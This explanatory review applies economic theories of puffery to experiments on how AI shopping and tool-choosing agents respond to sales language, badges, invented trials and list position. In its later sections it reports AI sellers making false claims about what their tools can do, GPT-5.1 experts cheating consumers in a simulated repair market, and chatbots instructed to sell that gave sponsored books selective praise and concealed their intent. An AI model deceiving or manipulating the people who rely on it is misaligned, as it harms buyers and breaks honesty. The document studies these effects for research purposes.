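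Headphones fit this explanation less well, because people may not replace them for years. A seller who plans to disappear after a season gets no repeat purchases, which should keep them from advertising heavily. But an honest company in a risky market might also fail before its customers come back. *Does Competition Increase Advertising?* (Lai and Ng, 2023) added that risk to a standard model of advertising as a signal and found that it could make firms advertise either more or less.

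Economists also disagree about what happens without repeat purchases. In the simplest model, with one good and one bad type of firm, such spending doesn't signal quality. Linnemer shows that it can if production costs vary among firms of the same quality, because price alone then can't separate good firms from bad ones. In *Look How Little I'm Advertising!*, Bagwell and Overgaard (2005) found that when advertising increases demand directly, a high-quality firm would charge more and advertise less than it would if buyers already knew its quality. An agent would be wrong to treat heavy advertising as a sign of quality in that market.

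Linnemer describes the older empirical studies as mixed, though three later ones, on cars, compact disc players and prescription drugs, support the idea that advertising can signal quality. That support doesn't extend to a phrase on a product page, because Nelson's argument requires an expense that a poor seller couldn't recover, and typing "world-class" costs nothing.

For advertising spending to signal quality, the buyer also has to see it. Linnemer cites earlier work in which firms can't use price and advertising together as signals if consumers observe the advertising imperfectly. An agent that reads listings may never encounter a product's television campaign. It could look for other costly commitments, such as a long warranty or an independent certificate, but those are informative even without Nelson's theory.

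### Praising sound and not comfort

Chakraborty and Harbaugh argue in Persuasive Puffery (2014) that a boast with neither liability nor money behind it can still be informative, because praising one feature means passing up the chance to praise another. If a seller writes "world-class sound" rather than "incredibly comfortable", a buyer who doesn't believe the sound is world-class can still infer that it is probably better than the comfort.

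Their numerical example can be applied to headphones. Each pair is good at either sound or comfort, scoring 3 on its strength and 1 on its weakness. Half of buyers care three times as much about sound as about comfort, and the other half the reverse. The price is equivalent to 10 points. A buyer who doesn't know which feature is the strength expects 2 points on each, so the headphones' net value is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 − 10 = −2. Buying nothing is worth zero, but about 12 percent of these buyers still buy because of individual reasons, which are modeled as random.

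Now the seller praises the sound, and buyers take this to mean that sound is the better feature. For buyers who care about sound, the value rises to 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 − 10 = 0, and half of them buy. For those who care about comfort, it falls to −4, and about 2 percent buy. Overall sales rise from 12 to about 26 percent. The seller would sell just as many by praising comfort, so it has no reason to lie about which feature is better.

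Boasting doesn't always help the seller. At a price of 6 points instead of 10, the same formula gives sales of 88 percent without the boast and 74 percent with it, because the seller has more buyers to lose than to gain. This fits the observation, which Chakraborty and Harbaugh cite, that companies in a weak market position use puffery most.

The symmetry isn't essential. If most buyers care about sound, sellers have a reason to praise it even when comfort is better, but buyers can give that praise less weight. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* shows more generally that an expert who always wants the same outcome, such as a sale, can still make believable comparisons of this kind.

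This is a good argument against giving every boast zero weight, but it supports only a narrow use of them. The agent should raise its estimate of the sound quality and lower its estimate of the features the seller didn't mention. For a user who cares equally about sound and comfort, the two changes cancel out in the example, so the boast shouldn't affect the choice. The boast also doesn't show that the headphones sound better than a competitor's. An agent that just added a point for "world-class" would make a mistake that the rational buyers in the model avoid.

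Boasts also carry no information if buyers expect none. Models of this kind always have a second solution, called a babbling equilibrium, in which buyers assume that boasts are unrelated to quality, so sellers have no reason to make them match. Giving boasts zero weight is then rational. In the model of Bao and colleagues, where puffery is pure noise, it affects purchases only when the buyer has limited attention and already leans towards the product. An agent that reads everything carefully would learn nothing from such puffery and would be at little risk of being swayed by it.

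### Listings written for agents

Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that puffery influences buyers only if the seller doesn't know exactly what each buyer wants. A seller who knows that a buyer cares about comfort will praise comfort whatever the product is like, and a rational buyer will discount the praise until it has no effect on the decision. Their argument therefore fails when sellers tailor text to each buyer. Cheaper text alone doesn't defeat it, because boasts are already free in their model.

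A person reading a printed advertisement doesn't reveal their preferences to the seller, but an agent can easily reveal its user's. If it asks a shop for "headphones for long flights, comfort most important", the shop's software could describe every pair as wonderfully comfortable in response. The agent would do better to ask for wireless headphones under $100 and compare the results itself. Even then, the seller may know the user's preferences from earlier purchases.

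A seller with room for only one slogan has to choose which feature to praise. The model doesn't require limited space, but Chakraborty and Harbaugh suggest that limited space may help buyers see the choice. A software-generated listing, by contrast, can claim world-class sound, unrivalled comfort and a legendary battery in the same paragraph. A rational reader learns almost nothing about the product's relative strengths from that. Sellers gain from such a listing only if some agents add up the compliments, so they have a reason to find out which agents do.

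Chakraborty and Harbaugh propose a remedy for fake reviews that might help here. A website could make each reviewer rank a product's features by giving one a 5, one a 4 and one a 3. Even a seller posing as a customer would then have to rank one feature last. A shopping platform could ask sellers for the same ranking, though it would still have to stop them from changing the order for each buyer.

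If agents began to prefer listings with the phrase "world-class", the 30 sellers in the first example who left it out could add it at no cost and with no legal risk. Once all 200 listings contained it, the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1. An agent can therefore use the small amount of information in a boast only while few sellers write their listings to appeal to agents that use it.

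## Controlled experiments on AI agents reading sales language

In the earlier example of 200 headphone sellers, a listing with "world-class" had a 53 percent chance of coming from a good seller, and a listing without it had a 33 percent chance. An agent choosing between two otherwise identical listings should therefore always pick the one with the boast, even though the boast is weak evidence. If good headphones are worth $20 more to the user than poor ones, the 20-point difference justifies paying only about $4 more for that listing.

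An experiment that only counts how often an agent picks the boastful product over an equally priced one can't measure how much weight the agent gives the boast. A rate near 100 percent could come from a gullible agent or from a rational one with nothing else to go on. To tell them apart, researchers have to set the boast against something the user cares about, such as a lower price on the other product or a limitation that makes the boastful one useless.

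### Praise for tools that do the same job

AI agents often need outside software to get a weather forecast or send an email. They can find it in a registry, a public directory where providers describe their own tools. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested whether praise in these descriptions changes which tool an agent picks. The choice resembles shopping, although the listings showed no prices.

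In each trial, a model received one request and two tool listings that described the same function, and had to call exactly one tool. Wang added praise to one listing and used neutral filler, such as "This entry is listed by the directory," to keep the two about equally long. Wang tested every pair in both orders.

Wang used four kinds of praise: superlatives such as "world-class", popularity claims that a tool was a favourite of developers, appeals to authority through endorsements from software architects or reviewers, and promises of results such as delighted users. A script confirmed that no phrase contained a number, a unit or a word describing a capability.

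Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance and ran the main tests on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. When the tool's description contained no praise, each model chose it about half the time. When Wang added all four kinds of praise, nano chose it in 96 percent of trials and mini in 90 percent, a rise of about 43 percentage points for both.

A superlative alone raised the share by 31 points on nano and 39 on mini. A verifiable specification, such as a forecast grid resolution of 9 km, had about the same effect, raising it by 28 and 40 points. Neither brought the share close to 100 percent, so the specification could have had a clearly larger effect than the superlative. By Grossman's reasoning, a buyer should treat the two sentences differently, because a rival might omit its resolution to hide a poor one, but a missing superlative gives no such reason for suspicion.

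The other kinds of praise had smaller effects. Popularity added 18 points on nano and 16 on mini, authority added 7 and 24, and promised results added 6 and 4.

A court might not call all of this praise puffery, although Wang describes it as having no checkable content. "Vouched for by well-known software architects" resembles "Recommended by audio experts", which is probably a factual claim. The stacked praise included similar phrases, such as "Highlighted by industry reviewers." Wang planned to have two blind raters check the phrases for verifiable claims and calls the results provisional until they finish. For now, the superlatives give the clearest evidence about puffery in the legal sense.

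### When the praised tool can't do the job

Wang also added the praise to tools that were worse for the task. In one case, the user wanted a forecast for Nairobi, and one tool covered only the United States while its rival covered the world. Nano and mini chose the worldwide tool every time, whether or not the US-only tool was praised. The same happened whenever the weaker tool lacked the region or language the task required.

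Praise increased wrong choices more when the weaker tool's limit was a number. One request involved a 300 MB file, and the weaker tool accepted files of up to 5 MB. Nano chose that tool in half the trials without praise and in 80 percent with it. Another request was for a web search that needed 15 sources, and the weaker tool returned only 5. Praise raised nano's choice of that tool from 8 to 68 percent of trials. Across four applications with numeric limits, the weaker tool's share rose from 16 to 51 percent.

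Mini was less affected by praise, which raised how often it chose the inadequate tool from 0 to 21 percent across the two applications it ran. All of those mistakes came in web search.

These results are worse for users than a biased choice between equals, because the chosen tool can't complete the task. Wang suggests that the hard cases required more than reading one number, since the file tool's limit was in megabytes and its rival's in gigabytes, and in web search the shortfall was fairly small. But the comparison looks easy in the calendar case, and nano still chose a tool with a limit of 5 attendees for a meeting of 40 in 35 percent of trials with praise. Wang acknowledges that six applications are too few to establish the cause.

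In an earlier, exploratory study, Wang compared a sales-heavy description with a neutral one on five models. The rate at which models chose the sales-heavy tool ranged from about 68 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about 95 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Claude showed almost no response to any single kind of praise. It was also the exception on coverage, choosing a praised tool with the wrong coverage in 18 percent of trials. The sales text in that study was longer than the neutral text and contained words like "fastest", so Wang relies on the study only for the direction of the effects.

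The order of the listings affected choices even more than praise did. When Wang gave nano and mini two identical listings, both models chose the first about 86 percent of the time and the second about 14 percent. Wang had shuffled the listings, so their position was no evidence of quality, yet it produced a 72-point gap. The 43-point shift from praise therefore doesn't show that the models believed the praise.

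For budget reasons, Wang tested mini on only 3 of the 11 kinds of task in the main praise test. Wang separated numeric limits from coverage limits after seeing the data, so the difference between them needs to be tested on new data. On three further kinds of task, which Wang had held back until the end, stacked praise again had an effect, of 35 points on nano and 31 on mini. No single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect on those tasks, but the tests were too small to detect effects below about 16 points.

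### What a sentence is worth in dollars

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, compared the effects of sales language and price. In a typical trial, a model received descriptions of two pairs of wireless headphones, each priced at $129.99, with 4.4 stars from 4,400 ratings, a 30-hour battery and the same specifications. One description ended with an extra sentence, such as "A product that people love." The model had to recommend one pair by answering "Left" or "Right".

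The first step gives the equal-price choice rate, meaning how often the model picks the product with the extra sentence when price and specifications match. The researchers then raise that product's price by 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26 percent and repeat the question at each level. The price-equivalent is the premium at which the sentence stops winning more than half of the choices. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product at a premium of g, then

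price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½.

The share of trials in which a model chooses the product usually crosses 50 percent between two tested prices, so the researchers draw a straight line between the results at those prices. Suppose a model chose the product in 70 percent of trials at a 12 percent premium and in 40 percent at an 18 percent premium. The share drops 30 points between the two premiums and reaches 50 percent after dropping 20, which is two-thirds of the way from 12 to 18, so the price-equivalent is 16 percent.

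The researchers tested each sentence in 1,152 trials, collecting 24 answers at each of eight prices for each of six pairs of headphones. They put the sentence on each product and on each side equally often, so that a habit of choosing "Left" would not look like persuasion. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the full set of sentences. The table shows its results for headphones, with a legal classification based on the US cases discussed earlier.

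| Sentence | Likely legal classification | Equal-price choice rate | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | Puffery | 67% | 0.7% |
| "A product that people love." | Puffery | Above 50% | 1.1% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | Fact | 70% | 1.3% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | Fact | 95% | 1.6% |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | Fact | 99% | 2.0% |
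| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | Fact | 100% | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | **Doubtful**, probably fact | 100% | 19.8% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | Fact | 100% | 21.4% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (rival: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | Fact | 72% | 22.3% |

For a $79 pair of headphones, "A product that people love" would be worth about 87 cents, while the number one claim would be worth about $17. The researchers treat anything below 3 percent as too small for their method to measure, so the 87 cents is best read as close to zero. The results for coffee machines were almost the same, at 1.4 percent for the vague sentence and 21.4 percent for the number one claim.

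The sentence about the serial number was meant as a neutral control, since hardly anyone chooses headphones because the housing carries one. At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the pair with that sentence 99 percent of the time, but the preference disappeared once the pair cost about 2 percent more. An audit that compared the headphones only at equal prices would have rated the serial number sentence as persuasive as the claim about 100,000 customers.

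The stronger sentences are also longer, which may explain part of their effect. To control for length, the researchers tested "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" against a neutral sentence of similar length on the rival product. The best-seller claim was still worth 10.6 percent. The effect of an endorsement on GPT-4o also depended on whether it made sense for the product. On a coffee machine, "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 1.9 percent, but "Recommended by coffee experts" was worth 21.6 percent.

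GPT-4o's 21 percent premium for the number one claim looks high. Both products already had the same rating from the same number of customers, so the sales figure should have added fairly little. The premium isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because a large number of buyers can be a sign of quality. Buecheler and colleagues don't say that the model acted irrationally.

### Differences between models

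The number one bestseller claim was worth less on most of the other models. Its price-equivalent was 8.0 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8.7 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5, 14.0 percent on GPT-4o mini and 15.1 percent on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. It was 15.4 percent on Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each option instead of text. Amazon's Nova Micro was the exception and kept choosing the number one bestseller even at more than double the price.

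A price-equivalent also depends on how sensitive an AI model is to price, so these figures don't rank the models by gullibility. In a simple version of the researchers' model, a sentence gives a product an advantage δ, and each unit of price premium subtracts λ, so the two cancel out at a premium of δ/λ. A high figure can therefore mean that the sentence had a strong effect or that price had a weak one.

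To separate the effect of the added sentence from indifference to price, Buecheler and colleagues offered each model two identical products without the sentence, one priced 10 percent higher. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the more expensive one in about 1 percent of trials. Nova Micro chose it in 44 percent, so its result for the number one claim probably reflects indifference to price more than a strong response to the claim.

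"A popular choice" was worth no more than 2 percent on any of the six text models the researchers compared. They tested "A product that people love" only on GPT-4o and Jev. It had no effect on Jev, which picked the first product when prices were equal.

The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. Rephrasing the question to the model changed some of the larger values by up to about 8 points. The sentence about 10,000 customers had an effect of 10 percent on one pair of headphones and more than 26 percent on another. With six pairs in each category and mostly one wording for each type of claim, the study can show that the "number one" claim outweighs vague praise on GPT-4o, but not that the ratio is exactly twenty to one.

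### Why the two results seem to conflict

Wang's results suggest that empty praise easily sways agents, while Buecheler and colleagues' suggest that agents barely value it. The most likely explanation is that boasts affect the choice when options are otherwise equal, but small price differences outweigh them. Buecheler and colleagues' data allow a direct test of this, because only the price changes while the model, products and sentence stay the same. In the clearest case, GPT-4o chose the pair marked "Only a few left in stock" 95 percent of the time at equal price, but stopped preferring it at a premium of less than 2 percent.

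The two studies also agree quite well where they measure similar things. "A popular choice" won 67 percent of ties on GPT-4o, 17 points above an even split. Wang's popularity phrase raised choices by 18 points on nano and 16 on mini. On GPT-4o, an effect of about that size at a tie was worth less than 1 percent of the price. Wang's phrase might have been worth equally little, but we can't tell because the tools in that study had no prices.

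Wording may also explain some of the difference. "A product that people love" is milder than "world-class" and resembles the promises of results in Wang's study, which had the smallest effects. Buecheler and colleagues never tested a superlative on its own; their "best-selling" and "#1" sentences also contain sales claims. The 1 percent figure therefore may not apply to "world-class sound". An obvious next experiment would be to run that phrase through the same price sweep.

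The choice of model also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a single model, GPT-4o, produced both strong preferences at equal prices and effects equivalent to only a tiny price difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded weakly to vague praise in both studies. Superlatives had no clear effect on it in Wang's exploratory study, and "A popular choice" won only 54 percent of ties in the headphone test.

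Praise did more than decide ties in Wang's tests with numeric limits. A tool that accepts 2 GB can take a 300 MB file and one that accepts 5 MB can't, yet praise made nano more likely to choose the 5 MB tool. Perhaps a difference between products outweighs boasts only when the model notices it and works it out correctly. That would fit both studies, since two dollar prices on adjacent cards are very easy to compare, but neither study varied the difficulty of the comparison while holding everything else fixed.

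Wang's 5 MB tool shows that a boast can distract a weak model from a fact that should have decided the choice, as well as settle real ties. Ignoring puffery can therefore change what users get. If boasts only settled ties, ignoring them would hardly matter, because either product would do.

### Invented trials and limited stock

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, ran a harder test of sales language by setting it against a brand already familiar to the models. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on skincare products, whose quality is hard for buyers to judge before use.

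Their first experiment measured how much a real brand affected the models' recommendations. Each model saw one real product, such as a CeraVe moisturiser, alongside nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and description of ingredients. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with about 67 expected by chance.

A small advantage was enough to offset the real brand's appeal. In head-to-head comparisons, the models chose the invented brand half the time if its price was 7.3 percent lower, if it had 1.6 times as many reviews, or if its rating was only 0.075 stars higher. When the invented brand's specifications were clearly better, the models chose the real brand in fewer than 5 percent of trials. The pattern was similar for Anker USB cables and Duracell batteries.

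A famous name is more informative than "world-class", since a model may have learned about the company's products in training. But its effect was much like that of the sentences in the headphone study. It decided nearly every choice between otherwise equal products, but a modest difference in price or rating outweighed it. Claude switched away from the known brand less readily than the other models. When a competing product had the smallest rating advantage that Chu and Hou tested, Claude chose it 22 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 83 percent for Gemini.

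In the second experiment, Chu and Hou made the specifications identical again and added sales copy to the invented brand. Without sales copy, the invented brand won about 4 percent of choices. One version of the copy said that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a "peer-reviewed clinical trial (n=120, p<0.01)", which did not exist, had confirmed its effect. With that version, the brand won 73 percent of choices.

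Claims about other users also worked, though less well. A description citing thousands of positive reviews and claiming that 92 percent of users had improved within four weeks won 51 percent of choices. Sales pressure had little effect. Copy about limited batches that sell out within days won 12 percent, a comparison with products at two or three times the price won 13 percent, and a warning about skin damage won 10 percent.

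| Sales copy on the invented brand | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented clinical trial | 55% | 69% | 99% |
| Invented user results | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| Comparison with expensive products | 0% | 34% | 3% |
| Limited stock | 0% | 32% | 1% |
| Warning of skin damage | 0% | 25% | 2% |

Vague appeals to authority were not much more effective than sales pressure. All three models chose the product "formulated with dermatologist input" between 12 and 15 percent of the time. They chose it more often when the claim included a trial, a sample size and a p-value, although they could not look up the trial. These details would make the claim easier to disprove in court, but inventing them took no more effort than writing "gentle and effective".

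Claude chose the product less often when the copy made stronger claims. When the copy named a Stanford laboratory, a journal, an award and a 97 percent recommendation rate, Claude chose the product 9 percent of the time, down from 55 percent. With the same copy, GPT-4o-mini chose it 93 percent of the time and Gemini 100 percent. Combining the clinical trial with the user results also reduced Claude's rate, to 21 percent. Chu and Hou tested only three strengths of each claim and treat the way choices changed with strength as exploratory, so these results don't establish that Claude was suspicious of the stronger claims.

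Chu and Hou calculate that the invented trial had the same effect as a 15.3 percent discount or an extra 0.17 stars. They looked up which discount in their first experiment had produced the same 73 percent success rate. This method is rougher than a price sweep because no model had to choose between the clinical claim and a lower price. The result also combines three models that responded very differently, so 15 percent may not describe any one of them well.

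Wang's result seems to contradict this. Adding invented statistics and endorsements to a description full of puffery lowered its share of choices by only 2 points overall. But three of the four models in that test already chose the puffed description over a plain rival almost every time, so the additions had little room to help. Against a familiar brand, vague praise usually failed, and invented facts had a visibly different effect.

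### Ratings, badges and position in whole shops

The tests described so far gave a model a few short descriptions and asked for an answer. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, a system that changes web pages just before an agent reads them. The agent browses a simulated shop, compares two products in separate tabs and adds one to the cart. The researchers tested 17 models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on 50 pairs of products.

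In one experiment, researchers inserted one of ten sentences below a product's title. "Wirecutter's top pick", which refers to a well-known review site, had the largest average effect, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and "This product is a best seller!" A free second item is a real benefit, so an agent that responds to it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

The effect of these sentences grew as the products became more alike. On GPT-5, the average effect was 13 points when the two products differed in rating and price, 22 points when they had the same rating, and 53 points when they also had the same price. On o3, the averages were 8, 19 and 48. These results support the idea that sales language mainly affects choices between otherwise equal products, and they come from different models and a more realistic shop than the headphone test.

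Ratings often outweighed the inserted sentences. When products differed in both rating and price, a higher rating raised o4-mini's likelihood of choosing a product by 81 points and GPT-5's by 62. When ratings were equal, most models relied on price, and Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper product by 93 points. In the weakest models, a product's position could override everything else. GPT-4.1 Nano chose almost entirely by which product it viewed first.

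Thirty people made the same choices with the unmatched pairs. The inserted sentences shifted their decisions by about 10 points, compared with −4 to 37 points for the models. Most of the human effect came from the Wirecutter line. People didn't take the tests with equal ratings and prices, where the models' responses were largest, so comparing GPT-5's 53 points with the 10 points for people would be unfair.

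Cherep and colleagues also found that a sentence about the user could nearly eliminate these effects. When the agents read that their user didn't trust expert recommendations, the inserted sentences had little influence on six models. When they read that the user valued such recommendations highly, the models followed them almost every time and largely stopped considering price and rating, which is closer to an all-or-nothing response than a gradual one.

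Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a mock shop with eight different products on a page. They shuffled the products' positions, varied prices and ratings, and randomly added three kinds of badge. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the rate to 24 percent for Claude, 20 percent for GPT-4.1 and 43 percent for Gemini, while a "Sponsored" tag lowered it to between 8 and 9 percent. A notice that only a few items remained had no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 but made Gemini less likely to choose the product.

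An extra 0.1 stars raised the same 10 percent share to between 15 and 20 percent. All three models chose products in the top row more often, but GPT-4.1 also chose more from the first column, Claude from the two middle columns and Gemini from the right-hand side. The researchers also had an AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The new text made no significant difference in three-quarters of the tests, but in one test it raised the product's share by almost 24 percentage points.

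Allouah and colleagues convert the badge effects into prices as well. In their statistical model, a product's appeal falls with the logarithm of its price, so the price increase that cancels out a badge is

e^(badge effect ÷ price effect) − 1.

For GPT-4.1, the badge effect is 0.80 and the price effect is 1.61, which gives about 65 percent. The figure is 92 percent for Claude and 138 percent for Gemini.

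These numbers are far above the 21 percent for the "number one" claim on GPT-4o. The models differ, and the badge may be more credible because it comes from the shop rather than the seller, but much of the gap probably comes from the setting. On a page with eight different products, a 1 percent increase in price reduced a product's sales by roughly 2 percent. With two identical pairs of headphones, raising the price of one pair by 2 percent reduced how often GPT-4o chose it from half the time to almost never, because the agent had nothing else to compare.

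The 1 percent price-equivalent of "A product that people love" therefore comes from an unusually easy comparison. On a real results page, where headphones differ in comfort, battery life and brand, an agent might let the phrase outweigh a larger difference in price, or it might equally ignore the phrase because there is so much else to read. These studies didn't test vague praise under those conditions.

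### The strongest claims are mostly claims of fact

The claims that moved agents most are largely ones a seller could be liable for. Under US law, claims about a number one sales rank, a clinical trial, or nine out of ten buyers keeping a product are factual. "Wirecutter's top pick" is false unless Wirecutter picked the product. Agents gave almost no value to the vaguest sentences in the headphone study, which is roughly how the law assumes a reasonable consumer would treat them. The main exception is Wang's finding that small models gave a superlative as much weight as a specification.

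The possibility of liability does not ensure that anyone checks a claim before an agent relies on it. The agents in these experiments chose products before anyone had tested the claims, and Chu and Hou's invented trial was very effective at persuading them. A court might later hold a seller liable for inventing a trial, but only after the user had received the moisturiser.

If GPT-4o's results carried over to the shopper with $79 headphones, an instruction to ignore puffery would keep the user from overpaying by about a dollar for the claim that people love the product. The user would still pay a $17 premium for an unverified sales rank.

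More capable models still have this problem, even if they read more carefully. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used as buyers Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest models in any of the experiments described here. The buyers chose among ten real tools for collecting data from Amazon, using only short descriptions. When they read the vendors' original text, 89 percent of their picks could answer the question, compared with 28 percent for random choice, so they evidently made good use of factual claims.

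AI sellers then rewrote the descriptions to attract more buyers. In the worst case, they falsely claimed that their tools returned so many kinds of data that the buyers' success rate fell to about 30 percent. The buyers couldn't tell true claims from false ones because both looked the same on the page and they had no other evidence. Tang and colleagues didn't test praise, so their result can't show how these models would respond to "world-class".

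## Simulated markets and tests of shopping tools in use

The claim of an invented clinical trial worked well in Chu and Hou's skincare test, but only one product in each comparison made it. Real sellers copy whatever works, so an agent would soon see the same claim on many listings.

### When every rival copies the claim

In a third experiment, Chu and Hou reused their lists of one known brand and nine invented ones with identical specifications. They gave the clinical-trial copy to none, one, three, six or all nine of the invented brands. The known brand always kept a neutral description. The table shows how often the models recommended the known brand and the share left for each brand that claimed a trial.

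| Brands claiming a trial | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | All three models | Left for each claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| 1 | 29% | 16% | 14% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 72% | 22% | 72% | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 89% | 47% | 91% | 75% | 4% |
| 9 | 99% | 96% | 85% | 94% | 0.7% |

The first brand to claim a trial did extremely well, and its advantage shrank with each brand that copied it. But in 1,414 test runs where some invented brands used the claim and others didn't, the models never recommended a brand without it. A seller in this market therefore has a reason to add the claim whatever its rivals do.

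Chu and Hou's figures don't quite fit their description of this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all of them end up worse off than if nobody had. The nine invented brands together got no recommendations when none of them claimed a trial and about 6 percent when all of them did, a slight gain. They would be worse off only if writing the claim, or defending it in court, cost more than those few sales were worth. The clear loser was the first brand to use the claim, whose share fell from 80 percent to less than 1 percent.

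The shopper's loss depends on whether any of the claims were true. If one of the nine brands had really run a trial and the other eight had invented theirs, the real trial would no longer stand out, and the models would mostly recommend the familiar brand. That is a sensible response to a claim with a likelihood ratio of 1. GPT-4o-mini was slow to respond this way. When six brands claimed the same sort of trial, it still chose one of them more than half the time.

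Puffery might lose its effect even faster because it is legally safe to copy, but the experiment didn't test it. Chu and Hou argue that technical defences alone can't solve the problem because each brand's marketing copy is legitimate by itself. That would be true of vague praise, but an invented trial is potentially false advertising, as they acknowledge, and a platform could catch many such claims by asking for the journal reference. A real company would probably respond with a trial of its own, but the known brand in the experiment never did.

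Shopping tools usually search for products before comparing them, and the search can matter more than the wording of the descriptions. In a small follow-up, Chu and Hou had a program send the models only the five products whose descriptions best matched the user's request. When every description was neutral, the known brand was never among the five, so the models could not recommend it. The clinical-trial claim barely affected the search, but it did influence the model's choice once the model read the descriptions.

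### Sellers who know more than buyers

The sellers in that experiment were fixed text. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, play both sellers and buyers. Their market resembles car repair, which economists call a credence good because the customer knows that the car is broken but has to take the mechanic's word for how badly.

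Each market had four sellers, called experts, and four consumers. A consumer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the expert could tell which. A big repair cost the expert 6 and fixed either problem, while a small repair cost 2 and fixed only a small one. A successful repair was worth 10 to the consumer, who could also stay out of the market and keep 1.6. Experts posted a price for each repair, and a consumer who chose an expert had to accept that expert's decision.

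With no further rules, an expert earns the most by always doing the small repair and charging for the big one. A consumer who foresees this expects the repair to work half the time, which makes it worth 5 on average, and should refuse to pay more than 3.4. Prices were whole numbers, so competition should have brought the price of the big repair down to 3.

The model didn't price that way. Experts given no goal set a price of about 8 for the big repair and planned to cheat every time, so a consumer could expect to lose 3 by buying. No consumers bought, and the market collapsed. The same thing happened with experts told to maximise their own earnings.

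Every consumer returned to the market under a liability rule that required experts to fix the problem. Experts could still do a small repair and charge for a big one, and those without a goal did. They charged about 8 for either repair, which left the consumer with 2, hardly more than from staying home. The expert made about 4 on average if it used the cheaper repair whenever that was enough. In theory, competition should have given consumers 5 and experts 1.

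This rule was also stronger than any rule a court could enforce, because the simulation removed the option of leaving a problem unsolved. No expert had to weigh the profit from cheating against the chance of getting caught. The result shows that these AI buyers would trade once the worst kind of fraud was impossible, but not whether the risk of a lawsuit would deter AI sellers. The experts also posted prices without advertising, so the consumers had no boasts to believe or ignore.

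How the consumers chose is relevant to shopping agents all the same. In another version, experts had to charge for the repair they actually did, but could still choose the wrong one. Experts told to maximise their own earnings posted average prices of 5 and 9, a profit of 3 on either repair, so they had nothing to gain by choosing the wrong one. No consumer bought from them. Experts without a goal posted 4 and 7, which made the small repair more profitable, and every consumer bought. The consumers apparently looked at how low the prices were and missed what those prices gave the expert a reason to do. (The first group of experts planned to cheat anyway, so staying away was lucky.)

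Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets without liability. Prices fell, and with self-interested experts nearly all consumers took part from the fourth round on, but the cheating continued. Letting consumers recognise an expert who had cheated them had no consistent effect. With self-interested experts, the four consumers together earned $160 when experts were anonymous and $55 when consumers could recognise them, less than the roughly $102 they could have had by never buying. With experts that had no goal, recognition raised consumers' earnings from $103 to $184.

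In an earlier laboratory experiment with almost the same rules, human sellers also gave too small a repair in 73 percent of the cases where a big one was needed. Reputation reduced overcharging more reliably among them than among the AI experts. Instructions affected the AI experts much more than reputation did. Those told to care about fairness, or about both sides' total earnings, almost stopped giving consumers too small a repair, but shoppers can't control what sellers tell their software.

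A simulation by Microsoft and Arizona State University, with 100 buying agents and 300 selling agents, also included sales tactics. According to Sumsub (2025), the buyers tended to take the first acceptable offer, and malicious sellers fooled them with tactics such as fake reviews.

### When the assistant writes the praise

The buying agents in these simulations worked for the buyer, but Salvi and colleagues instructed the chatbots in their e-book experiment to sell. People who used these chatbots chose sponsored books nearly three times as often as people who used a search engine. The catalogue held 5,495 Kindle titles. Each chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers found no significant differences between the models.

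The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no better than the others. Yet the chatbots used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for the rest. Praise based on random sponsorship is equally likely for good and bad books (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it is not evidence of quality. Readers had no way of knowing this, and the praise came from the assistant they had asked for advice.

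Readers were more likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot attached more caveats to the alternatives or described them more flatly. Salvi and colleagues found no such link for superlatives, so praise may not have driven readers' choices. But nearly every sponsored book got superlatives, which left hardly any variation to measure. The chatbots also chose their own tactics, so the links may not be causal. For example, some readers' questions might have invited caveats and also made those readers easier to persuade. Outright fabrication was rare and only about 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books.

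Most people who missed the bias suspected nothing. When users of the openly persuasive chatbot did report bias, about 80 percent of the products they named as promoted were sponsored. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, 41 percent of participants still chose a sponsored book, and the share reporting bias fell from 22 to 15 percent.

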